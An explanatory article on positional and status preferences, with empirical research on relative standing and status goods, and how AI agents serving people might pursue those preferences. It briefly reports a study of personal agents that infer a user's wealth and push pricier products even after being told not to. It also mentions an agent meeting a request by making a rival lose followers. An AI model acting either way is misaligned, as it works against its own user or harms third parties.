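# Positional and status-seeking preferences of people served by AI agents

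## What are positional preferences, and how does an AI agent come to serve them?

A positional preference is a preference about how one stands relative to other people. Someone who wants the largest house in the street, rather than just a large one, has a positional preference, which a neighbour can frustrate by building an extension. Economists and sociologists have long used such preferences to explain why people who already live comfortably go on competing for money and honours. These preferences now matter for AI too, because people hand tasks to AI agents, systems that plan and take actions on someone's behalf. An agent that serves a person faithfully will also serve their wish to be ahead of others, which cannot be satisfied for everyone.

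Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, work in the same small field and each wants to be better known than the other. Each has an AI agent that helps with papers, pitches talks to conference organisers, runs a social media account and looks out for prizes and vacant posts. Either researcher can get what they want, but not both at the same time.

In economics, an agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so Ana and Ben are each the principal of their own agent. A preference ranks outcomes: Ana prefers a year in which colleagues cite her more than Ben to a year in which they cite her less. A utility function represents such a ranking by giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The numbers have no natural unit, since doubling all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a mathematical study of principals who each act through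 an agent, therefore rescales the utility functions of principal and agent to a common standard before comparing them. The paper splits a principal's control over an agent into two parts: how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's, and how capable the agent is of pursuing them. Ana would like both to be high, though Ben has some reason to hope they are not.

### Veblen, Hirsch and the positional good

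The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people accumulate wealth mainly in order "to rank high in comparison with the rest of the community". He thought this was driven by invidious comparison, his technical term for rating people against one another by their worth, which he used without implying blame. In his account, a man who owns less than the people he classes himself with is chronically dissatisfied. Once he reaches their level, he strives to pull well ahead of them, and each gain soon becomes the standard from which he measures the next.

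Veblen concluded, and later writers have agreed, that a productive enough economy could one day give everybody enough if people wanted only comfort, but that no general increase in wealth, however fairly shared, can satisfy people who each want to outdo everyone else. The history he gave for this desire, from trophies taken in raids to modern property, is conjecture, and he measured nothing. He also accepted that people seek wealth for comfort, security and power, so ranking emulation first was his own judgement. The logical point does not depend on that judgement, because an equal rise for everyone leaves their ranks unchanged.

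The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but did not define it precisely, and later writers have used it in different senses. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as a scarce good whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some of these goods are physically scarce, like Old Master paintings. Status symbols are socially scarce because they stop conferring status when many people own them. Others are subject to crowding, as when so many tourists find an undiscovered destination that it no longer counts as undiscovered, even though its beach is as beautiful as before.

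Most economists today follow Robert Frank, who defines a positional good as one whose value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. A good suit for a job interview, for example, looks poor beside better ones. Philosophers usually use Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's definition, under which a good is positional if its value to its possessor depends on that person's place in its distribution. Both definitions rest on comparison, which is what matters for status, so here a positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. Goods of Hirsch's kind can be called fixed-supply goods, the plainer name Tyssedal recommends.

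The two classes overlap but are not the same. Access to the sea is in fixed supply, but people would enjoy it just as much if they never thought about their neighbours. Hirsch's version matters in its own right because people who care nothing for status can still end up competing. Tyssedal gives the example of ten people and three attractive jobs. If employers choose by education, the three best-educated people get the jobs, and if all ten then study for two more years, there are still only three jobs. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, compares this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view and soon everyone is on tiptoe.

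### Rank, the things rank buys, and esteem

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of a group. Scholars define it in two ways. Weiss and Fershtman (1998), in *Social status and economic performance*, treat it as a ranking of a society's members by their traits, assets and actions, on which those members broadly agree. Psychologists treat it as something closer to esteem. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) defines it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, and distinguishes it from power and financial success. Under both definitions, status depends on a reference group, the people with whom someone compares themselves. Ana may not mind being unknown on her own street, because her reference group is her research field. Peers' opinions matter a great deal in research because, as Weiss and Fershtman point out, the people who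 benefit from a discovery often reward it with recognition rather than money.

When Ana says "I want to be better known than Ben", she could mean at least three different things. She may want the higher rank for its own sake. Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, gives an evolutionary argument for this kind of preference. In many animal species high rank brings food and mates, so natural selection could have favoured a liking for rank, much as it did for sweet things, and the liking would persist after it stopped being useful. Evolution is much less likely to have produced a desire for the most advanced university degree. Culture has to link rank to degrees, wealth or citations, and Postlewaite expects that link to vary between societies and over time.

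Ana may instead want rank for what it gets her. A job candidate cares what the interviewer thinks because the interviewer decides who gets the job, and may not care once the decision is made. Postlewaite's main example is a model of marriage built with Harold Cole and George Mailath. The people in it care only about what they and their children consume, but couples pool their wealth and the richest men marry the richest women, so everyone saves more than they otherwise would to attract a richer partner. An observer who saw only the savings would wrongly conclude that these people value relative wealth for its own sake. Their behaviour changes with the rules. In a variant where men inherit a rank unrelated to wealth, the same people with the same tastes have less reason to save. Their concern for rank is instrumental, whereas the inherited taste in the previous paragraph would be intrinsic.

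People may also want esteem without caring who ranks below them. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, call this an individualist orientation towards status and contrast it with a competitive one, the wish for more respect than others get. Their experiment and survey pointed to the competitive kind. In principle, everyone could satisfy an individualist wish at once, as in a research team whose members all respect each other's skills. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, explain that this is harder in practice because people judge each other against a baseline, which is roughly what others in the same group do. Where nearly all dog owners clean up after their dogs, nobody is admired for doing it, and anyone who doesn't earns a good deal of contempt. Even honesty and kindness, which are not comparative qualities, win esteem partly by standing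 out. So Ana may have no wish to rank above Ben and still have to work harder for her colleagues' admiration as Ben and the others improve.

The three wants differ in what Ana would gain if a serious error came to light in Ben's best-known paper while no post or prize was open. If she wants rank for its own sake, she would gain something. If she wants only the job, she would gain nothing. If she wants esteem, she would gain little, because Ben's error would change her colleagues' opinion of her at most slightly, by shifting the baseline.

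### A formula for the positional concern

The simplest way to write down an intrinsic concern for standing is

u = w + p(w − average w)

Here w is a person's well-being apart from any comparison with others, the average is taken over the reference group including that person, and u is the resulting utility. The number p measures how strong the positional concern is. At p = 0 only w counts, and at p = 1 a lead of one point over the average is worth as much as one more point of well-being.

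Suppose Ana has w = 10, Ben has w = 6, and p is 0.5 for both. The average is 8, so Ana's utility is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 and Ben's is 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. Three possible changes show how the formula works.

| | Ana's w | Ben's w | Average | Ana's u | Ben's u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Ana gains 2 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Ben loses 2 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Both gain 2 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 7 |

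When Ana gains 2, Ben's utility falls by half a point solely because he compares himself with her. Ana's utility likewise rises by half a point when Ben loses 2. When both gain 2, each person's utility rises by 2 because the gap between them hasn't changed.

In a group of n people who share the same p, one extra point of w raises the recipient's utility by 1 + p(1 − 1/n) and lowers each other person's by p/n. In a field of a thousand researchers nobody would notice a loss of that size, but the losses add up to p(1 − 1/n), the same amount that the recipient gained from the comparison. The comparison part of the formula is therefore zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain always equals the others' total loss. The whole formula is not zero-sum, because total utility in the table rises whenever total w does. The comparison terms also cancel only if everyone shares the same p. If Ben did not care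 about standing, his p would be 0 and Ana's success would not lower his utility.

Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, use a version that is easier to ask about in a survey, v = x − δ × average x, where x is a person's income. If w is income, this is the same formula on a different scale, with δ = p/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, δ is one third, so if the average stays fixed, a third of what Ana gains from an extra unit comes from the improvement in her relative position. Alpizar et al. also tried a version that uses the ratio of a person's income to the average. They acknowledge that real comparisons are more complicated than either version, since some people compare themselves only with those above them and others only with their own class.

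The formula also measures distance from the average, not rank. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024), a study of how a seller should price such goods, uses a pure rank measure. It defines a buyer's status as the share of consumers at lower levels plus half the share at the same level. Suppose everyone buys either a standard or a premium version of a product. If a tenth of them buy the premium version, each premium buyer has a status of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. If half of them do, that status drops to 0.75. Average status is 0.5 however many people trade up.

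Neither of the other two wants requires a positive p. If Ana wants a job, rank enters through w, which jumps when she is hired. If she wants esteem, w includes her colleagues' regard.

### How the preference reaches an agent

An agent most directly comes to serve a positional preference when a user asks it to, as when Ana types "get me more followers than Ben". If she has 4,000 followers and Ben has 5,000, her agent could satisfy the literal request equally well by gaining her 1,001 followers or by making Ben lose 1,001. Most people would be shocked to learn that they had asked for the second, so an agent has reason to interpret such requests with some care.

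An agent can also infer the preference without being told. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed an alternative to building fixed goals into machines. As Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* summarises it, programmers should have machines figure out what people want by observing how people behave. Russell means "want" broadly. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he uses "value" as a technical term for the desirability of anything, "from pizza to paradise". This definition includes the wish to outrank a colleague, which is why pride and envy are a special difficulty for Russell's scheme.

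Agents already infer things about their users that nobody has told them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines personal AI agents that infer a user's wealth from context and recommend more expensive products to richer users. It calls this pattern adversarial delegation, including when the user has explicitly asked the agent not to do it. Wealth is not a status preference, so applying this to status preferences is an extrapolation, but an agent that can infer wealth from a conversation can probably also notice that Ana looks up Ben's citation count every morning.

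It is less clear what the agent should conclude from that, because Ana may enjoy being ahead or may expect to compete with Ben for a chair next year. Postlewaite's savers show how easily the second motive can be mistaken for the first. An agent that makes this mistake will assign Ana a positive p that she does not have, and may keep working against Ben after somebody else has been given the chair. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends that a good assistant should not presume certainty about a person's preferences, and should recognise that they often derive from values which can take priority over an immediate request. Ana's agent may only need to ask her what the numbers are for.

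The third route is a request for something in fixed supply, and it is the easiest to miss. When Ana tells her agent "get me the job", she mentions nobody else and may wish every other applicant well. But there is only one post, so an agent that raises her chance of getting it lowers the other applicants' combined chance by the same amount. How common such requests are depends on how many of the things people want are in fixed supply. The essay *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) objects that Hirsch saw such goods everywhere. There can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but the number of companies is not fixed, and in many skilled professions employers are always looking for more people. On that view, "get me a job" involves much less competition than "get me the job". The objection is fair for most of the labour market, but it applies less to Ana, who wants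 a particular chair in a small field.

Any of these routes can lead to a loyal agent serving the preference, meaning one that pursues its own principal's preferences and gives other people's interests no weight of their own. Not every developer wants to build such an agent. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, Anthropic asks its model Claude to be helpful to society as well as to the people it works for. The strictly loyal agent is still the case to start with, because any harm it does comes from the preference rather than from a fault in the agent. Suppose only Ana has such an agent, and it understands her perfectly. It does what she wants, but Ben may still be half a point down, as in the table. One question is what a single loyal agent does to people other than its principal, and whether that counts as harming them. Another is whether, once Ben and then the rest of the field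 have agents as good as Ana's, the agents together raise everyone's w or spend their principals' time and money on a ranking that would have been much the same without them.

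## How much do people care about relative standing?

How far a loyal agent would go against Ben on Ana's behalf depends partly on p, the strength of her positional concern. Researchers have tried to measure this concern by asking people to choose between imaginary societies, by comparing the happiness of people with richer and poorer neighbours, and by observing what people will pay to get ahead or to set others back. Most find that many people care about relative standing, but estimates of how much they care differ widely between methods. It is also hard to distinguish wanting rank for its own sake from wanting what it brings.

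### Choosing between two societies

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway reported the best-known survey in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000; in the second, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so the second world gave them twice the purchasing power. About half chose the first.

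If w is income in thousands of dollars and the average is what other people earn, the formula u = w + p(w − average w) gives the first world a value of 50 + 25p and the second 100 − 100p. The first is better whenever p is above 0.4, so about half of the respondents had a p above that. The threshold depends on how people value money. If they care about proportional differences in income, so that w is the logarithm of income, it rises to 0.5.

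Answers also depended on what was being compared. Solnick and Hemenway found that people most wanted to be ahead of others in physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time. Alpizar et al. found that people cared more about relative standing for cars and houses than for vacations and insurance, possibly because other people can see cars and houses. An agent that learns that someone wants a bigger house than their neighbors has therefore learned very little about whether they want a longer vacation than other people.

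These choices are hypothetical, and people may choose differently with real money. Respondents may also not accept what the question stipulates. If everyone else were twice as rich, they might expect to be outbid for houses near good schools, whatever they are told about prices. They could then choose the lower income without caring about rank, so the survey probably measures both concern for rank and concern about what an income can buy. In *Distributional Preferences in Larger Groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli also used hypothetical incomes, but asked people to choose between whole distributions covering seven or more individuals. Their subjects favoured distributions that were better for the person at the bottom, so people who care about their own position may also care about the poor.

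### Richer neighbours

Studies of reported happiness don't rely on imaginary choices. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer matched Americans' answers about their well-being to average earnings in the areas where they lived. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more said they were less happy. He had data on the same people over time, including several measures of their well-being and behaviour, and concluded that the pattern did not come from unhappy people moving to rich areas or from people there using the word "happy" differently.

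A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness by about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, that puts δ in Alpizar et al.'s version of the formula close to 1. As δ approaches 1, p, which equals δ/(1 − δ), grows without limit, and at δ = 1 nobody would gain anything if everyone's income rose together. This is hard to reconcile with the half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents who preferred a higher income even if others earned more than they did.

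Luttmer thought that people's concern for relative consumption was the most likely explanation, but he called his evidence for it suggestive. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) distinguishes four ways richer neighbours can affect a person. They may pay for better public services, raise the cost of living, give a hint of what one could earn later, or invite direct comparison. In its US data, well-being was higher when people in the same ZIP code had high incomes, and lower when people elsewhere in the same metropolitan area did. People could plausibly envy richer areas nearby while benefiting from better public services in their own, but the lower well-being could also reflect a higher cost of living in the region, without any envy.

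A lottery is a cleaner test of concern for rank, because a neighbour's winnings reveal nothing about one's own prospects. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) cites, as contrary evidence, research on the Dutch postcode lottery which found that people did not become less happy when their neighbours won. That counts against a strong general concern for rank, although people may resent a neighbour's luck less than a higher salary.

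### Finding out what colleagues earn

Card and his co-authors ran an experiment using a website, launched by the Sacramento Bee in March 2008, where anyone could look up the pay of California's state employees, including those at the University of California. They emailed a random selection of employees at three of the university's campuses to tell them about the site, and surveyed all employees a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from about 19% to almost 50%. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the new users had looked up colleagues in their own department.

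The main analysis covers 6,411 people. Among those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered an index of satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, a fifth more than in the control group. These averages include many people who never opened the site, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. People in the lowest-paid quarter of each department accounted for most of the overall effect. Those who earned more than the median reported no change.

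The formula does not predict this asymmetry, because it implies that discovering a lead over the average helps a person as much as discovering an equal shortfall hurts. Card and colleagues found that being behind hurt people, while being ahead helped them little or not at all, so a better formula would use a smaller p for leads than for shortfalls. Ana might be an exception. When the researchers compared faculty with the whole campus instead of their own department, satisfaction did rise among the better-paid professors, but the sample included few faculty.

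There is some evidence that workers care about rank itself. When the researchers put both rank and the size of the pay gap into one model, rank predicted the reactions of below-median workers and the gap no longer did. Workers who learned they were near the bottom also became less satisfied, which counts against the rival explanation that workers care only about their own future pay and treat colleagues' salaries as information about it. If that were so, they should have become more satisfied, because a low position suggests there is room for a raise. But the researchers could not rule this explanation out entirely, since a worker might come to expect higher pay and still be unhappy, for example because getting the raise would mean a fight with the employer.

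The study design does not rule out that some respondents cared about fairness rather than rank. One of the three questions behind the satisfaction index asked whether the respondent's wage was fair in relation to others in the department. Someone who learned that an equally good colleague earned far more could be angry about the injustice without wanting to earn more than anybody. An agent should seek equal pay for that person, but higher pay than the colleague's for someone who wants rank.

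Only about a fifth of the employees answered the survey, so the respondents may not have been typical. The researchers partly addressed this by sending some Los Angeles employees a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. This email reduced the response rate about as much as the original but had no clear effect on lower-paid employees' satisfaction or job plans, so neither the words "pay inequality" nor the loss of respondents seems to have produced the main result. Two to three years later, the departure rate in the lowest-paid quarter was about 2.3 percentage points higher among people who had received the original email, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether dissatisfaction led people to leave.

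### Paying to make others poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested this more directly. They brought 116 people, mostly students, to a laboratory at Warwick University in groups of four. Everyone first placed bets with money from the experimenters. Two players in each group, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received larger stakes and then a gift, which everyone could see on their screens. After the betting, the favoured players had about £11 each on average and the others about £6. Each player could then anonymously destroy the others' money by giving up some of their own, at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed.

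In the experiment, 62.5% of the players destroyed other players' money, although doing so could not make anybody richer. The average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. The share of players who destroyed money hardly changed when the researchers excluded those who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. Players usually destroyed more of the richest group member's money than anyone else's.

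These results are weaker evidence for a large p than they seem, because Zizzo and Oswald found no correlation between the price of destroying money and the decision to destroy it. In a group of four, destroying one pound of another player's money lowers the average by a little over 25 pence, counting what the destroyer gives up. Under the formula, doing so at a price of 2 pence is worthwhile for anyone with a p above about 0.09. The threshold rises to 0.57 at 10 pence and to 4 at 25 pence. A p of 4 would mean caring four times as much about a lead over the average as about money itself. The share of players who destroyed money should therefore have fallen steeply as the price rose, and Zizzo and Oswald had expected the 25 pence price to stop most of the destruction.

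Something other than rank must have motivated the players. Those who had not received the gifts seemed to care whether the others deserved their money, and targeted gifts more than winnings. The favoured players seemed to expect attacks and to retaliate in advance. Later researchers have suggested that some people simply enjoy the power to harm. The setting may also have contributed, since destroying money was the only thing to do at that stage. The experiment shows that many people will pay to make somebody else worse off, at least anonymously and for small sums, but it does not give a usable estimate of p.

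### Platinum cards and worthless stickers

Demand for status is hard to observe in ordinary shops because expensive goods tend to be better. Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2018), in *Status Goods*, avoided this problem by working with an Indonesian bank that sells platinum credit cards to high-income customers. They compared demand for the platinum card with demand for a plain-looking card with identical benefits. More customers wanted the platinum card, and its holders were more likely to use it in social settings. In a second experiment, they found evidence of positional externalities, the losses of relative standing that one person's gain imposes on others.

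A customer might want a platinum card even if the bank gives the same benefits without it, because they expect the card to impress a client or a future father-in-law. That customer would care about rank for what it brings. In the third experiment, raising people's self-esteem seemed to reduce their demand for status goods. If it did, they wanted the card partly to think better of themselves. The working paper stated the effect on demand without reservation, but the published article calls the evidence "suggestive".

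Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, went further and used a good with no benefits. They recruited 224 people at the University of Essex and put them in fixed groups of four. In each round, participants earned tokens worth 50 pence by dragging sliders, then decided how many to spend on "decals", digital stickers with the laboratory's logo that vanished at the end of the round. Afterwards they saw how many each member of the group had bought. The purchases were anonymous in half of the sessions, and in the other half they appeared beside computer-generated usernames that hid people's real identities.

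Almost two-thirds of participants bought no decals in a typical early round. Average spending was about three tokens, out of earnings that were mostly between 20 and 30. But people in the anonymous groups bought decals too, so some people will pay for a comparison that nobody else can connect with them. Showing this requires a good with no other use and a buyer whom nobody can identify, which neither a survey nor a credit card sale provides. Average spending was about one token higher with usernames, though the difference was not statistically significant, and usernames helped keep spending up in later rounds.

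In the last five rounds, Freer and colleagues let participants revise their purchases after seeing what the others had bought, so participants no longer had to guess. People who care only about rank should buy exactly one decal more than the person just below them, since any more is wasted. Only about a third of the buyers did so, and revisions that changed the amount wasted increased it more often than they reduced it. The researchers therefore rejected a pure rank model. In the salary experiment, by contrast, rank mattered more than the gap. The two experiments may measure different things, because one recorded how people felt about their pay and the other recorded what they would spend on decals.

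Participants spent roughly one token more for each extra token in the group's average. This conflicts with any formula like the one used here, in which an extra unit of w is worth the same to Ana however much Ben has. Someone who followed such a formula would buy either as many decals as possible or none, whatever the others did. In the best-fitting of the seven models the researchers compared, people compare themselves with each rival separately, mind falling behind more than they enjoy getting ahead, and care less about distant rivals than close ones. The formula is still convenient for adding up gains and losses, but it describes people's behavior poorly.

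The researchers acknowledge that stickers and sliders are dull, and some participants may have bought stickers because they had nothing better to do. The share of buyers also roughly doubled as soon as revisions became possible, before anyone had made one, which suggests that the rules can change how much people compete as well as reveal it.

### Differences between groups and cultures

Harvard staff, California employees, British students and rich Indonesian bank customers do not represent people in general, and the researchers measured something different in each group, so their results cannot show whether one culture is more positional than another. Freer and colleagues mention two studies of other groups. One documents competition over visible consumption in Chinese villages. The other found that Black and Hispanic households in the United States spend more on visible goods than otherwise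 similar White households.

The second difference may reflect a stronger taste for status, but, as with Postlewaite's savers, it may instead reflect different rewards. If strangers tend to assume that a person is poor, that person has more reason to buy a good coat or car, because it does more to correct their assumption.

People may also buy visible goods to feel part of a group. *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed* (Lundy, Raman and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,963 collections of NFTs, which are tradable records of ownership for digital images. The results suggest that a collection becomes more valuable as more people join it, and that buyers pay more for rare items within a collection. The data cannot isolate a concern for rank, because rare items may also be easier to resell at a profit. Still, an agent that saw only the purchase could easily mistake a wish to join a group for a wish to outrank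 its members.

### What an agent could infer about one person

Suppose Ana turns down a job paying $100,000 in a department where everyone else earns $200,000, and takes one paying $50,000 where everyone else earns $25,000. Her agent could work out, as above, that her p is greater than 0.4. Even in this simple case, the agent would have only a lower limit, and it would have to assume that she chose the job for its relative pay, not because the second department was in a nicer town or would make her its head.

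Most of what an agent sees is less informative. Ana may check Ben's citation count every morning because she likes being ahead of him or because she wants the chair. Suppose the agent starts out thinking these explanations are equally likely, and that 80% of people who enjoy being ahead would check such a number daily, compared with 60% of people who only want the chair. Her habit then raises the probability that she cares about rank itself from 50% to only 57%. Another year of the same habit adds little, because both explanations predict that she will keep checking.

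The agent learns much more if somebody else gets the chair and Ana still checks. Suppose 80% of people who enjoy being ahead would keep checking, but only 10% of those who wanted the chair. The probability that she enjoys being ahead then rises to about 91%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in the better experiments, where researchers removed the practical benefits of rank and looked at how much of the behaviour remained. An agent cannot remove those benefits for Ana, so it has to wait for that to happen. It also has to allow for explanations it has not listed, such as that she has come to like Ben's work.

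Even 91% confidence that p is above zero gives no indication of how large p is. The agent could start from what is known about people in general, but people vary widely. Half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents had a p below 0.4 for income, and most of the Essex participants in the early rounds would not spend 50 pence to be ahead. Ana may also have a different p for citations than for salary, and may mind falling behind Ben far more than she enjoys leading him. Freer and colleagues observed each participant for fifteen rounds in a setting they had designed for the purpose, and still did not have enough active revisions to estimate the weights that individuals put on envy and pride. An agent would have years of Ana's behaviour to go on, but each action could have many possible motives. It could perhaps learn that she cares how she compares with Ben, and in which areas of her life. But it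 would have little basis for estimating p precisely enough to decide how large a loss to Ben she would want in exchange for a given effort or expense.

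## Is status always zero-sum?

Rank is zero-sum. If Ben is ahead of Ana, her agent can't put her first without putting him second. But people also use the word "status" for esteem and for their own sense of how they are doing, which are not necessarily zero-sum.

### Why nobody can raise everyone's rank

Suppose a field has five researchers and everyone agrees on their ranking. If each person's score is the number of colleagues ranked below them, the scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. When Ana climbs from fourth place to first, she gains three points and the three people she overtakes lose one each. The total stays at 10 however the ranking changes, and in a field of n people it is always n(n − 1)/2. Ana's agent can therefore raise her score only by lowering someone else's.

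The total also stays the same if some places are worth more than others, as long as each place is worth the same no matter who holds it. First place may be worth far more than second, but a new order only changes who gets which value. The total can change if people differ in how much they care. Suppose being first rather than second is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben. If Ana moves ahead of Ben, she gains 3 and he loses 1, so their combined satisfaction rises by 2. An AI that aims to raise the total could make this change, but an AI that must leave nobody worse off could not.

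A more exotic argument is that some people should get extra weight for metaphysical reasons. On certain theories about observers and simulated worlds, some people's experiences have more "measure" than others', meaning roughly that they are more real. If Ana's measure is twice Ben's, and she gains 10 from a contest in which he loses 10, the weighted total is 2 × 10 − 10, a gain of 10. Even if the argument is sound, Ben still loses his place. Ana also has no good way to find out whose measure is larger, Ben could make the same argument in his own favour, and it is hard to see how two people in the same conversation could differ in measure. An agent therefore could not do much with the argument.

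In *Fragmented status doesn't help*, published on Overcoming Bias, Katja Grace distinguishes two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether one person's gain always means an equal loss for others. She calls this constant-sum, and it is what "zero-sum" means here. The second is whether the benefits of status add up to zero. All five researchers might enjoy having a place in their field, which would make the sum positive, and still be unable to move up together.

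In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Bertrand Russell (1954) borrowed Leibniz's word "compossible" to describe desires that a single state of affairs can satisfy together. Two partners who want their firm to prosper have compossible desires, but two rivals who each want to be richer than the other do not. Compossibility is a property of a set of desires, so an agent could not find a conflict by examining Ana's wish to outrank Ben on its own. Her wish is compatible with Ben's wish to write a good book, and conflicts only with his wish to outrank her.

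An agent that serves only Ana can ignore this conflict, but an AI that tries to give everybody what they want cannot. Its job is difficult even when people want things for what they are, such as a fast car or a comfortable house, though greater wealth and knowledge make it easier. The job becomes impossible when several people each want to own the longest yacht in the harbour, whatever its length, because only one of them can.

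The second AI could let people take turns at the top, but over a full cycle everyone's average place would be in the middle. With two people, it could also send whoever was at the bottom on a trip at nearly the speed of light, so that a year on Earth lasted only a month for the traveller. If they swapped places after a year, then after two years on Earth each would have experienced twelve months at the top and one at the bottom, but the person at the top would have had nobody around to outrank. Or the AI could use drugs to make everyone feel admired. That might satisfy people who want the feeling, but Ana wants to be better known than Ben, and the drugs would not make her better known. The AI might also consider changing what people want, but whether it may do so is a separate moral question.

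The argument assumes that everyone cares about the same ranking and wants rank itself. Most replies to it reject one of these assumptions.

### Many ladders

In *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (2018), Jeff Kaufman points out that status requires only local agreement. A hundred villagers cannot each be the most respected person in the village, but they can all agree that even the least respected villager ranks above any outsider. If every village thinks this way, everyone is near the top of the hierarchy that matters most to them. Kaufman says that subcultures such as birdwatching and folk dancing work similarly. He compares this to driving, where most people can be above average by their own standards if some value speed and others value safety.

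Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo compare themselves in research, chess and singing. In each, the best gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Singing | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each ladder provides 3 points, whoever comes first. How much status the three of them feel they have depends on which ladders they care about.

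| What each person cares about | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All three ladders equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Half research, half their own best ladder | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Their own best ladder only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Adding ladders does not by itself raise the total. When all three people give every ladder the same importance, they share the 3 points more evenly, but the total is still 3. A reader replying to a post by the Finnish writer Sotala makes this point, arguing that a person's overall standing is their position in a game multiplied by the game's importance, and that games compete for importance just as people compete for positions.

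The total doubles only when the three disagree about what matters. Then Ana doesn't mind losing to Ben at chess, and Ben doesn't mind ranking below her in research. Nozick (1974) argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that everyone could see themselves as near the top if each gave most weight to what they were good at. He thought a society's best chance of avoiding large differences in self-esteem was to have no common view of which qualities count. He doubted that any central campaign could achieve this, because people would start to compare how much each had contributed to it.

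Grace considers the idea weak. She quotes David Friedman, who argues that each person cares about status as they perceive it, and Will Wilkinson, who writes of a small-town woman whose prize for a pie at the State Fair could keep her happy for years. Grace replies that anyone who rises within their own group still pushes somebody else in it down. She adds that having more groups could be good or bad, depending on how people measure their status. Suppose a group of a hundred people splits into ten groups of ten. On average, each person then has 4.5 people below them instead of 49.5, and the same is true of the people above them. They feel worse off if they count the people below and better off if they count the people above. If they go by the share of the group they outrank, as in *Allocating Positional Goods*, the average stays at 0.5 and the split only brings the extremes closer together,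 with the top score falling from 0.995 to 0.95.

The two sides make different assumptions about the people at the bottom of a ladder. Grace assumes that they care about the ladder, but in the last row of the table, they don't. Real groups include both kinds of people. The worst player in a chess club probably joined because chess matters to them. At a university, the drama students may see everyone else as their audience, while the student politicians see the drama students as voters, and both groups are content. New ladders therefore raise the total most when outsiders don't mind coming last but are still there for others to compare themselves with.

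Some ladders matter to almost everyone. Kaufman accepts that even a person whose whole social life is folk dancing will look up to a senator or a film star. He also finds that his status in different groups doesn't simply add up, because he could enjoy all of it at once only among people who belonged to all the same groups. In the example, if everyone gives the research ladder a weight of q and their own best ladder a weight of 1 − q, the total is 6 − 3q. For Ana and Ben, q is probably close to 1, because both have made their careers in the same small field.

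Some people may also have no quality on which they compare well with others. Nozick imagines someone who scores lower than everyone else on every quality that others consider important. Telling this person that they had achieved a lot given their limited abilities would only introduce another comparison, on which they happen to do well.

Belonging to several groups has another advantage, even if it does not raise the total. The Late Enlightenment's *How to Game Status Hierarchies* (2012) describes it as spreading social risk, because someone who falls out with their poker friends can spend more time with their birdwatching friends. AI might make suitable groups easier to find. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect cheap AI assistance to let people try many fields quickly and find out what they are good at. Ana's agent might find her a neighbouring field where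 she would be the leading figure. Ben would then have one fewer rival, but everyone already working in that field would have one more.

### Esteem that people give each other

Everyone in a group can gain esteem at once, although they cannot all rise in rank. In a team of five, each member has an opinion of the other four, and all 20 opinions can improve together because no opinion limits any other. But if each member instead ranks the other four, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the team's total is always 30, so one member can gain points only if another loses them. Esteem is therefore zero-sum to the extent that people rank each other rather than judge each person separately. Brennan and Pettit's account of the baseline for esteem suggests that people often do rank each other, but not always.

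Sotala distinguishes two dimensions of how people treat each other, dominance and warmth, and argues that only dominance is zero-sum. A kind and competent person can raise other people's standing by drawing attention to their good qualities, without losing any standing in the process. Sotala suspects that this seems more obvious to people in Nordic countries, where social conventions play down differences in dominance. This is a personal impression, but Postlewaite would also expect cultures to differ in how much they reward rank. Another participant in the discussion adds that when people defer to each other's expertise, everyone benefits from better decisions.

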